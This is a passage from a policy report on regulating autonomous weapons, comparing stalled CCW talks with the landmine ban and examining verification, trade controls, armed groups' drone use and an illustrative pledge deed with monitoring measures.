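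Diplomats interviewed by Blanchard and Goussac thought that such declarations could shape expectations and help lead to a treaty, but several warned that governments sometimes treat a declaration as the final step. American mine policy is a further reason for doubt, because the Biden administration made an exception for Ukraine even though the policy named specific weapons and places. A declaration in general terms would leave a government even more room to make exceptions, because nobody could say exactly when the government had broken it.

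### Drawing the line between banned and allowed

Under the landmine ban, a device's legal status depends on whether its victim sets it off. After more than twelve years of talks, governments have not agreed on a comparable test for autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that, after the November conference, Thöni told AFP the next phase should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows with limits.

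Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban weapons that inherently lack "meaningful human control", ban those that target people, and regulate the rest. Human control is a matter of degree. According to media investigations that the Guardian cites, the American military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If one officer had to approve them all, she would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. Fifty officers sharing the work would have three minutes for each. In both cases a human approves every target, so a treaty would have to specify how much time and information a person needs for the control to be meaningful.

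A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be clearer, because a government could hardly claim that software trained to recognise human bodies was designed to find tanks. But the same drone might be able to recognise both, and its user might need to change only a setting to switch between them. A drone that attacks vehicles will also kill the people inside, so the ban's drafters would need to decide whether those people count as targets.

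In *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (Lieber Institute, 2026), legal consultant Natalie Nunn looks for a model in earlier CCW protocols. The protocol on blinding lasers banned a specific kind of weapon before armies used it widely, but still allowed range-finders and other useful lasers. The protocol on incendiary weapons covers only those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and governments have argued ever since about munitions that do so incidentally. Nunn therefore wants rules that depend on what a weapon may do in use, whatever its designers call it. This would close a loophole but make breaches harder to prove, because what a drone may do depends on its software and orders as well as its design.

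### What investigators can learn from a wreck

Investigators can usually tell from the remains of an anti-personnel mine how it went off. Exceptions such as the Russian MOB are fairly rare.

Suppose instead that a small drone hits a van and kills the driver. Investigators recover a motor, a camera, a radio and a damaged circuit board with a chip that can run image-recognition software. At least four explanations fit this wreck:

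- A pilot watched the video and steered the drone into the van.
- A pilot chose the van, and software steered the drone over the last few hundred metres after jamming cut the radio link.
- An officer ordered the drone to attack any vehicle on that stretch of road, and the software picked the van.
- The software searched a wide area for anything that looked like a military target, and picked the van.

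The drone was acting as an autonomous weapon if its software picked the van, but not if a pilot chose it, even if software steered the drone at the end. The hardware can be identical in both cases. The drone's memory might show which happened, but the explosion may have destroyed it or the attacker may have encrypted it. Even a complete copy of the software may not help if it can work in both modes and no record of that flight survives. A wreck without a radio would be more suspicious, but a pilot could still have chosen the target before launch.

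Investigators might fill the gap with other evidence, such as intercepted radio traffic, testimony from captured operators, manuals or a manufacturer's sales brochure. They might also find a pattern across hundreds of strikes that they could not see from one wreck. If drones kept hitting moving vehicles deep inside an area where jamming blocked every signal, software was probably steering them. But investigators would still need to establish whether people had chosen the vehicles in advance.

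The usual difficulty with mines in Myanmar is telling which side laid them. After a drone strike, investigators may well know which army launched the drone, but not whether it broke a rule that a person must choose the target. This is a worse problem for a campaign to shame a government, because the government can answer that a soldier chose the target.

Nunn proposes that a treaty require audit logs and other means of tracing how a weapon made an attack. These would help a member that wanted to prove its innocence, but a state outside the treaty would have no duty to keep such logs or show them to anyone. If members regularly released theirs after disputed strikes, an outsider's refusal might begin to look like an admission. However, armies have good reasons to keep these records secret, since the records reveal how the weapons work and where they fail.

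The destruction of stockpiles is among the strongest evidence in the landmine record, but it would also be weaker evidence under a treaty on autonomous weapons. Inspectors can watch soldiers blow up mines, but if they watch an engineer delete targeting software, they can't be sure that nobody kept a copy.

### How useful autonomy is in battle

Some armies not bound by the landmine ban, notably the American one, had little interest in mines anyway, but armies seem to want autonomy in weapons much more than they wanted mines.

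Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* lists the attractions of these weapons. In theory, an autonomous weapon can work without a constant radio link, so it can go where jamming would stop a remotely piloted drone. It can also help an army that is short of soldiers, and if it is cheap, its owner can afford to lose it.

Autonomy could make each hit much cheaper. Suppose, hypothetically, a piloted drone costs $500 and reaches its target one time in five because of jamming, so each hit costs $2,500. If $100 of extra electronics for autonomous guidance raises the success rate to three in five, each hit costs $1,000. An army that found a similar saving would be reluctant to give it up because of criticism abroad.

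The available accounts of recent wars do not establish how often software picks the target. Blanchard wrote in 2026 that autonomous weapons were causing daily casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances. Both may be right if Blanchard includes drones that finish an attack on a target a pilot chose.

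The use of AI in Gaza and Iran is weaker evidence of demand for autonomous weapons. The Guardian reports that Israel and the United States used AI-enabled targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes there, but people can use such systems and still choose the targets themselves. Their use does suggest that armies value speed, and requiring a human to approve each target limits how fast an army can strike.

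At a CCW meeting in July 2022, Russia, India and the United States also argued that autonomy would protect civilians, and Russia added that machines cannot panic. Cuba answered that a human's tendency to panic might be a good thing. A machine that never panics may still mistake a farmer for a soldier, and nobody has shown that autonomous weapons make fewer such mistakes in war. But the argument that autonomy protects civilians gives states outside a treaty a humanitarian defence, which very few states still offered for anti-personnel mines by 2024.

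A ban limited to autonomous weapons that attack people might require armies to give up less than a general ban on autonomy. Some of the diplomats Blanchard and Goussac interviewed expected autonomy to be used more commonly in weapons for close-in defence than in attacks on people. If they are right, an army could follow the narrower ban and still keep autonomous defences against missiles and drones. States outside the treaty would be more likely to follow this ban than a general one, but they might do so only while they had little use for the weapons it forbids.

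### Visible victims

The landmine campaign could show governments thousands of people who had lost limbs, while the case against autonomous weapons has rested mostly on harm that might come later. Kamnerdrat (2026), a master's student at Peking University, compares the two campaigns in *From Landmines to Algorithms* and argues that this reliance on future harm has let opponents dismiss the warnings as futuristic or alarmist.

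Some diplomats think the talks will progress only after a widely publicised disaster. They told Blanchard and Goussac that Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 had helped bring about the treaty that banned them two years later. An incident with an autonomous weapon might have less effect. Campaigners could point to unexploded cluster munitions in a field, but people killed by a drone have the same injuries whether software or a pilot chose them, so campaigners would first have to prove that autonomy was to blame.

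The ban on blinding lasers is the main evidence that states can act before a weapon has victims, and Nunn thinks they should follow that example with autonomous weapons. But in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter points out that Russia and, before it, the Soviet Union provided much of the impetus behind earlier pre-emptive bans. No great power is playing that role for autonomous weapons, and Russia now leads the opposition. The laser ban therefore doesn't show that an early ban is possible when the states developing the weapon object.

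### Allies on both sides of a treaty

Most American allies joined the landmine ban, but several important ones might stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Six governments reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement, and all of them except South Korea belong to the Mine Ban Treaty. Belgium is the only NATO member among the seven states that led the push for a binding treaty.

An American commander could easily work around a Belgian refusal to assist if British and German troops were free to take part. Even an ally inside the treaty might not know it was assisting in a breach. Belgium might, for example, share radar data with an American unit without being told whether a pilot or software would choose the targets. Assistance with landmines is easier to recognise, since Norwegian engineers can see that the boxes they are loading contain mines.

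Kamnerdrat notes that public pressure led France and Britain to break with the American position on mines, and that the campaign on autonomous weapons has not yet had a similar effect on a major military power. This could change, since the Dutch parliament called for binding rules in 2019 and the parties that formed Germany's government in 2021 addressed the subject in their coalition agreement. But a coalition agreement lasts only as long as the coalition, and Germany was reportedly among the governments resisting binding law in November 2026.

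Ukraine reportedly supported or was willing to accept a protocol, even though it is at war and depends heavily on drones. That support may not last, since Ukraine has tried to suspend the landmine ban.

### Whether the trade can be closed

The end of the mine trade was the clearest change among states outside the ban. It was possible partly because mines are physical goods with few civilian uses. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, depend on cameras, processors and software, most of which also have civilian uses. An exporter could sell a piloted drone that broke no rule, then send the customer a software update that let the drone choose its own targets, and the update would not pass through customs.

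Targeting software may be expensive to develop, but unlike a mine factory, it costs almost nothing to copy. One leak or willing seller could therefore supply every buyer. Nunn warns that autonomous targeting spreads through software, military doctrine and procurement, and would leave no equivalent of a minefield to clear.

A treaty could still restrict sales of complete weapons by established arms companies. The protocol on blinding lasers already bans the transfer of those weapons, and Nunn wants similar limits on systems that select and attack people. Members would also stop buying, which would make exports less profitable. These restrictions might delay a small army that lacked programmers, but they would hardly affect the United States, Russia or China, which can develop their own weapons.

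### Why the second campaign has been slower

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines got its treaty five years after it was founded, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, still has no mandate for negotiations. In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer examine why by comparing the campaign with those on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They argue that campaigners modelled their strategy on these earlier successes and did not adapt it enough to a different kind of weapon.

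A central difficulty, as Carpenter summarises their argument, is that campaigners can describe the problem in several ways. They can warn that autonomous weapons will kill civilians by mistake, or argue that nobody, soldier or civilian, should die by a machine's decision. More accurate weapons would resolve the first objection but not the second, which is about human dignity. Campaigners have also had to decide whether to oppose all autonomous weapons or only those that target people. Carpenter thinks these disagreements help reluctant governments confuse the issue and divide the movement.

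Kamnerdrat describes friction inside the campaign, citing a 2020 study by Matthew Breay Bolton and Cayman Mitchell. Campaign leaders wanted to focus on civilians and humanitarian law, and pressed a group of academics and roboticists to drop their arguments about arms races and global security. Some of these experts felt that this weakened the case. Kamnerdrat also reports the criticism that a total ban would ignore the defensive uses of AI, but the treaty that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2022 would have regulated many autonomous weapons without prohibiting them.

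Better campaigning might have won over a few more governments, but it is less likely to have won over Russia or the United States. The landmine campaign was well organised, had photographs of victims and made a simple demand about a weapon of declining value, yet it persuaded neither country to join the ban. The differences between landmines and autonomous weapons probably explain more of the delay than the quarrels among campaigners do.

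### Leaving the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of a mine ban did five months after the CCW's disappointing result in 1996. If the 98 states that the campaign counts as supporters all belong to the CCW, they make up about 77% of its 128 members. They would win in any forum that decides by vote.

In 2022, Human Rights Watch recommended negotiating a new treaty only among states that shared its aim, with decisions by majority vote and an early deadline. The talks could follow the landmine model, with a supportive government as host, or the UN General Assembly could start them, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

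Many governments are more hesitant to negotiate outside the UN. The diplomats interviewed by Blanchard and Goussac generally thought that such talks would have less legitimacy and that states should exhaust the UN's options first. Some regretted how quickly supporters of the nuclear ban had left the consensus-based forums. The General Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 and held consultations in New York in May 2025, but its members meant these to support the CCW's work, not replace it.

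After the CCW's 2021 review conference ended with little more than an agreement to keep talking, Carpenter predicted that the next meeting about a treaty would not be in Geneva. That was too optimistic, as states met there again in March 2022 and have kept returning. She had also written that a new process would need a government willing to lead and fund it, as Canada did for mines. The seven states that proposed a one-year deadline are obvious candidates, but making a proposal inside the CCW commits a government to much less than hosting a treaty conference that the United States and Russia oppose.

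The new deadline may delay such a conference further. Before November 2026, governments that Blanchard and Goussac consulted agreed that it was too early to choose another route while the expert group's mandate was still running. The group now has another mandate, so governments can make the same argument until the end of 2028. States that did take another route would have a draft to start from. In 2025, 39 CCW members considered the expert group's working text a sufficient basis for the group to complete its task. However, Løvold reports that the group had to water down its final report heavily in September 2026, so supporters might prefer the 2025 text.

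### The case for a treaty without the great powers

Carpenter argues that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions "dramatically altered even the behavior of nonsignatories". On this view, which is close to Bower's, a treaty on autonomous weapons could influence Russia even if Russia did not sign it. She also cites Margarita Petrova's research on how campaigns stigmatise states that block an agreement, so that even a failed conference can help build a norm.

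The mine record supports part of this, since states outside that ban stopped exporting mines and began to apologise for keeping them. It offers much less support for a claim about dramatic changes in use. Carpenter's other example, the nuclear ban, is weaker. She suggests that the treaty may have contributed to a joint statement by five nuclear powers that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used almost the same words in 1985, so the five governments did not need a new treaty to arrive at that wording.

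Critics reply that the treaty would restrain the governments that least needed restraining. Some diplomats told Blanchard and Goussac that their states did not want tighter limits than their present or future enemies had. Russia's neighbours left the landmine ban for similar reasons, and they might never join a ban on autonomous weapons. Other interviewees thought that any agreement would achieve little without the states most likely to develop such weapons, usually meaning China, India, Russia and the United States.

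These critics prefer to keep the military powers in the negotiations and agree on rules for use, even modest ones. Blanchard thinks a "ban or bust" attitude leads people to overlook the range of possible agreements, from shared interpretations of existing law to political commitments. Some diplomats believe the CCW's discussions have already influenced how governments develop and buy autonomous weapons. They may be right, but people who attend such meetings have an interest in believing this, and confirming it would require evidence from defence ministries.

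Supporters of a treaty have a good answer to part of the objection that major military powers would refuse to join. Several of these powers have a poor record of obeying humanitarian law, and some interviewees saw no reason to give them the final say on new rules. A treaty could also restrain its members, some of which will have capable drone industries, even if no outsider followed it.

The choice between the two approaches depends on how much the powers would concede if they stayed in the talks. In November 2026, supporters of a treaty gave up one demand after another to keep Russia and the United States in the talks, and got neither a ban nor a specific rule on use in return. If the expert group produces concrete limits that both powers accept by 2028, the critics will have a strong case even if the limits are voluntary. If it produces another statement that existing law applies, the supporters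 will have lost two years in which armies could build these weapons into their plans. Supporters of a later treaty would have to persuade states outside it to give up weapons they already relied on.

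## Could armed groups be brought to limit autonomous weapons

Armed groups could not join a treaty on autonomous weapons, just as they cannot join the Mine Ban Treaty. Any limit on them would have to come from a written pledge, a ceasefire agreement or control of their suppliers. There is no confirmed case of an armed group attacking people with an autonomous weapon. But many groups have drones, and a software change might be enough to make a piloted drone pick its own targets.

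### The drones they have

The ICRC surveys its field offices each year about the armed groups they deal with. *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025* (Bamber-Zryd, 2025) reports that 12% of more than 380 groups, or about 46, use aerial weapons such as drones, while around 90% use infantry weapons and explosives. *Non-state armed groups in the sky* (2024), a policy brief, reports that more than 65 groups are known to possess drones, a figure that Swissinfo attributes to the Danish Institute for International Studies. The two numbers are compatible because a group may own drones only for surveillance.

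*African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) describes how armed groups in Africa have recently moved from using drones for surveillance to using them in attacks. ADF Magazine, published by the American military's Africa Command, reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist movement in northern Mali, carried out more than half of them. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that armed drones played a key role in four simultaneous attacks by Islamic State West Africa Province on Nigerian forces in October 2025.

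*How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90% of drone attacks by armed groups in the Middle East and North Africa. Yet *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that Myanmar has had one of the world's highest rates of drone use by armed groups since the 2021 coup. Both could be right if a few Middle Eastern wars account for most attacks and Myanmar has more than any other country outside the region. The two studies probably also count different things.

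### Confirmed use and forecasts

None of these figures shows that software chose a target. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, August 2026) reported that some armies already had fully autonomous weapons, such as anti-missile systems on warships, but that nobody was known to have used one against people. It also listed Sudan among the wars in which AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons had appeared. One of the two main sides in Sudan is an armed group, the Rapid Support Forces, but the report doesn't show that this group has such weapons. The ICRC (2026) likewise says autonomous weapons are mostly used against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. Blanchard's claim that such weapons cause daily casualties in Ukraine conflicts with these accounts, but that war is between two state armies.

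The lack of confirmed cases is fairly weak evidence that there have been none. Several companies claim that their armed drones can strike autonomously and in some cases already have, and the ICRC calls these claims extremely difficult to verify. Investigators will find it even harder to check on a rebel unit that wants to hide what it did, since the companies at least want publicity.

In a 2015 open letter quoted by the Forum on the Arms Trade (2018), AI and robotics researchers wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons reached the black market and terrorists. In June 2026, the ICRC predicted that they would spread to armed groups and criminal organisations. Eleven years after the letter, cheap drones that could carry the software have spread widely, but no armed group is confirmed to have used an autonomous version.

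### Weapons from a friendly government

An armed group could get an autonomous weapon from a government, capture one, or make one by adding software to a commercial drone. Iran's arming of the Houthi movement in Yemen is an example of the first route. According to *Drones as weapons*, from the South African research institute ISS Africa, outside support, technical knowledge and control of territory, especially transport routes, appear to influence which drones a group acquires.

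Governments could agree to transfer autonomous weapons only to other states. The CCW's mine protocol already contains such a rule, and the United States accepted it while refusing to join the Mine Ban Treaty. The military powers might find this easier to accept than any limit on their own forces. They would still have to withhold the weapons from rebels they favour, and secret deliveries are hard to prove. For example, the UN's allegation that Ethiopia had sent mines to Puntland led to two denials and an inconclusive inspection.

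A rule for states would also not cover deliveries between armed groups. ADF Magazine reports that Al-Shabaab and Islamic State Somalia are both working with the Houthis to develop their drones. Governments have agreed on little even for ordinary armed drones. *Why drones need to be part of the UN disarmament debate*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that an American-led attempt in 2016 to set standards for the export and use of armed drones produced no concrete results. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* says that states are making and exporting armed drones at much higher rates than before.

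### Captured weapons

A captured mine works for whoever lays it, so Myanmar's armed groups can use mines captured from the army. The maker of an autonomous weapon could build in a lock so that only the original owner can use it. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), guidance for Ukraine's armed forces, recommends protection against unauthorised manipulation. It also recommends that a drone that loses contact should return, shut down or disable itself.

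If an army lost 200 autonomous drones and the locks meant to stop captors from using them held on 95%, the captors would have 10 working weapons. A 95% reduction would be a great success with mines, but if the captors copied the targeting software from one of those 10 drones, they could use it in as many drones as they could buy, and the locks would only have delayed them. Armies may also not want drones that shut down when they lose contact, since they value autonomy partly because it works under jamming.

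### Commercial drones and free software

Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo attribute the rapid spread of drones among Myanmar's armed groups partly to widely available commercial components and open-source knowledge, which the groups share through informal networks. Makers and sellers could check their customers, question large orders from war zones and keep records that help investigators trace a drone. But these measures depend on cooperation across a very large civilian market, and a buyer turned away by one shop can send someone else to another.

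Pressure on manufacturers has worked for at least one other weapon. The American companies Textron and Orbital ATK said they would not make cluster munitions, although American law allowed it. The Forum on the Arms Trade gives much of the credit to a campaign that urged banks not to invest in producers. But cluster munitions have no civilian use, so these companies could drop them without losing other customers. A company that sells drones to farmers and surveyors would lose those customers if it stopped making them, and a rebel workshop has no investors whom a campaign could pressure.

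A company can refuse to sell a program designed to pick out people as targets, and can keep the program's code secret. But once a developer publishes free software that recognises people and vehicles, nobody can recall every copy.

Armed groups went on making their own mines after the open trade in factory-made mines had ended, which shows that controlling the legal trade may achieve little. According to UNIDIR's *Do not try this at home!*, improvised weapons appeal to armed groups because they are fairly cheap, accessible and hard to trace.

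Autonomous drones are in one way easier to control than home-made mines, because a village workshop can make a mine from local materials but cannot make a processor or a camera. Armed groups that want such drones will therefore depend on imported electronics. Controls could make the drones more expensive and keep the most capable ones from groups without government backing. They probably won't stop a group with money and a few good programmers from getting a crude version, so what its commanders are willing to do will still matter.

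### What humanitarian organisations have tried

No armed group is known to have made a pledge on autonomous weapons, and neither Geneva Call nor the ICRC appears to have offered one. Geneva Call worked with 186 armed groups and unrecognised authorities in 2025 and received 15 new written commitments from groups in six countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The subjects the report names include famine, humanitarian access and the environment.

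Geneva Call's main work on drones in 2025 was with a state, Ukraine. It wrote the guidance on unmanned systems with the Ukrainian drone command, and estimates that the guidance reached 8,950 people that year. It had already trained volunteer units that formed after Russia's invasion and now serve under the Ukrainian army.

The guidance's chapter on autonomous systems could serve as a starting point for armed groups. It calls for "meaningful human control" over the choice of target and the moment of attack. Forces must not use autonomous systems in densely populated areas except in cases of "imperative military necessity", and should otherwise use them only where they know how many civilians are present and can intervene. Operators should receive special training, and units should log every mission.

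The text is not entirely consistent. It defines autonomous systems in much the usual way, but requires human control over target selection. A drone used this way would hardly be acting autonomously. The checklist at the end is clearer, because it leaves the final decision to attack with the operator. However, a superior commander can authorise a launch even if the crew has not confirmed every item.

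The ICRC has directed its appeals on autonomous weapons to states. In August 2026, its joint call with the UN Secretary-General warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people autonomously and asked states for new rules. The ICRC's work with civilian hackers is a closer model for armed groups. It published eight rules for hackers in wartime and, according to Bamber-Zryd, has begun to discuss the law with some of the main hacker groups. It could publish similar rules for drone pilots without waiting for a treaty or any leader's signature, but there would be no promise to follow them and no one to check compliance.

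Ceasefire talks are another opportunity to persuade armed groups to limit autonomous weapons. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026) sets out options for mediators and ceasefire monitors dealing with drones. A ceasefire can forbid all armed drone flights, so that monitors don't need to know whether a pilot or software chose the target. The FARC's clearance of mines during peace talks also supports this approach.

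### An illustrative deed on autonomous weapons

The draft below illustrates what a pledge would have to contain. No organisation has proposed it, and no armed group has agreed to it. It follows the structure of the mine deed and takes some of its safeguards from the guidance for Ukraine. It could not reuse the mine deed's reasoning, which starts from the "limited military utility" of mines, because few commanders would consider a drone that finds its own targets to be of limited use.

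Commanders would need a definition they could apply just before a launch. One possible test is whether a fighter has chosen the particular person, vehicle or building that the weapon will hit. If nobody has, and software could choose the target after launch, the weapon would count as autonomous under the deed. An example is a drone sent to hit any vehicle on a certain road.

The main terms might read:

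1. We will not attack unless one of our fighters has seen the particular target and approved an attack on it. The only exception is for weapons that shoot down incoming missiles or uncrewed drones.
2. Approval applies to that target alone and ends after two minutes. A weapon that has not struck by then must break off.
3. We will not send any armed drone, piloted or autonomous, against a target in a town, a village or a camp for displaced people.
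4. We will not give autonomous weapons, or software for them, to anyone else.
5. We will issue these rules as orders, train every drone crew in them and punish those who break them.
6. We will record the time, place, video and approving fighter for every attack, and keep the records for two years.
7. We will let independent monitors inspect our drones and records, question crews in private and publish their findings.

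The draft limits attacks but, unlike the mine deed, does not ban possession. Some ordinary camera drones can already follow a person by themselves, so a group that owned one might breach a possession ban on the day it signed, depending on how the ban defined a weapon. A ban would, however, be shorter and might seem stricter.

The two-minute limit is there because a van that carried only fighters when the pilot approved the attack may have picked up a family 20 minutes later. Two minutes is an arbitrary figure, so negotiators would need advice from people who fly these drones. Negotiators would also need worked examples to show fighters, since the MILF's leaders sincerely believed that the mine deed allowed bombs set off by a string.

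A group would give up the most by accepting the third term, because it would protect an enemy headquarters in a town from drones. Many commanders would refuse it for that reason. It is also the easiest term to check, since a monitor needs to know only where a drone struck, not how it chose its target.

### Evidence for a monitor

A monitor could learn something from each of the following, though a dishonest group could get round all of them.

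| Evidence | What it could establish | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and training material | Whether the leaders passed on the rules | Commanders may ignore them |
| Private interviews with crews | Whether pilots know the rules and follow them | The group may coach its pilots |
| Video and control records | Whether a pilot saw the target and when the approval came | The group may delete or edit files |
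| Test flights of drones the monitor picks | Whether the drone breaks off without approval | The group may change the software afterwards |
| Wreckage and witnesses | Where and when the attack happened, and who was hurt | They rarely reveal who or what chose the target |

A monitor's most useful check would probably be to compare the group's records with outside reports. If hospitals, journalists and villagers reported 40 drone attacks in six months and the group produced recordings of 36, the monitor would first ask about the other four. If those four had caused most of the civilian deaths, the group would need a good explanation for the missing recordings, even if nobody could prove that software had chosen the victims.

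Keeping such records is possible, at least for an organised army. Swissinfo's *How Ukraine's army is learning to protect civilians* reports that Ukrainian forces record each drone's whole approach to its target and save the video in a central database. Geneva Call's security officer in Ukraine says this makes it easier to hold pilots accountable. A guerrilla force with scattered units would find a central database harder to run, and it would worry that the videos could lead the enemy to its launch sites. It might agree to hand the videos over after several months, when the sites no longer mattered, but monitors would then learn of a breach too late to prevent the next one.

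### Reasons to try

Most armed groups are willing to talk to the ICRC. It was in contact with 64% of the groups in its 2025 survey, and Bamber-Zryd reports that a group's own reluctance ruled out contact in only 2% of cases. Insecurity ruled it out for 13% of groups and government restrictions for 9%. This is encouraging, but groups may be less willing to sign a deed limiting autonomous weapons. Talking to the ICRC can bring a group medical aid or news of its prisoners, whereas signing a deed would mean giving something up.

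Most groups also have no armed drones yet, so they would give up little by signing. That makes signatures easier to get, but if 20 such groups signed, all 20 would comply in the first year without changing their behavior. The benefit would come later, if some of them acquired drones after their commanders had accepted the rule. The MILF needed about a decade to teach its fighters the mine ban, which is a good reason to start before a weapon is in use.

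Geneva Call could start by asking the armed groups that signed its mine deed. Dozens of groups promised in that deed to contribute to "the further development of humanitarian norms for armed conflicts". Those that still exist could reasonably expect to be consulted on autonomous weapons, and they could point out which terms their own fighters would ignore.

A drone unit might also lose less than it seems by giving up autonomy. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable are immune to jamming, as Swissinfo reports from Ukraine, and a pilot can aim them all the way to the target. A group that could get them would have less need for autonomy. But these drones still require trained pilots, so a group that is short of pilots might prefer autonomy.

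### Reasons to expect little

Drones are a cheap way for a weak force to hurt a strong one. Allen (2026) argues in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that easier access to them has given armed groups in Africa an advantage over governments. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said at a forum reported by the ICRC that defences against drones remain comparatively expensive. If autonomy widens this advantage, a group that renounces autonomous weapons gives up more than many signatories of the mine deed did. Armed groups that depended on mines to hold ground usually kept them, even when they wanted recognition abroad.

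Governments are setting a poor example. Asia Times reported in September 2026 on concerns that a slide towards fully autonomous weapons was well under way in Ukraine. Geneva Call complains more generally that some states disregard humanitarian law while certain armed groups engage with it, and warns that this weakens the rules for everyone. A rebel commander whose fighters are being attacked by a government's autonomous drones will not easily agree that a person must approve every strike by his own drones. Both sides could make the same pledge through a special agreement, which Common Article 3 encourages, but a government that regards the rebels as terrorists may refuse to sign anything alongside them.

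Governments might also object to the training that would come with a deed on autonomous weapons. Fighters trained under the mine deed learn which devices to give up, whereas drone crews would learn to identify their targets more carefully. An army those crews attack could call that military help.

Some of the African groups that use armed drones the most are among the least likely to sign a commitment to limit autonomous weapons. JNIM and Islamic State West Africa Province have shown little interest in the approval of foreign governments. The Azawad Liberation Front is a more plausible candidate because it wants its own state. It already uses armed drones, so a limit on how it chooses targets would affect its conduct immediately, and monitors would have attacks to examine.
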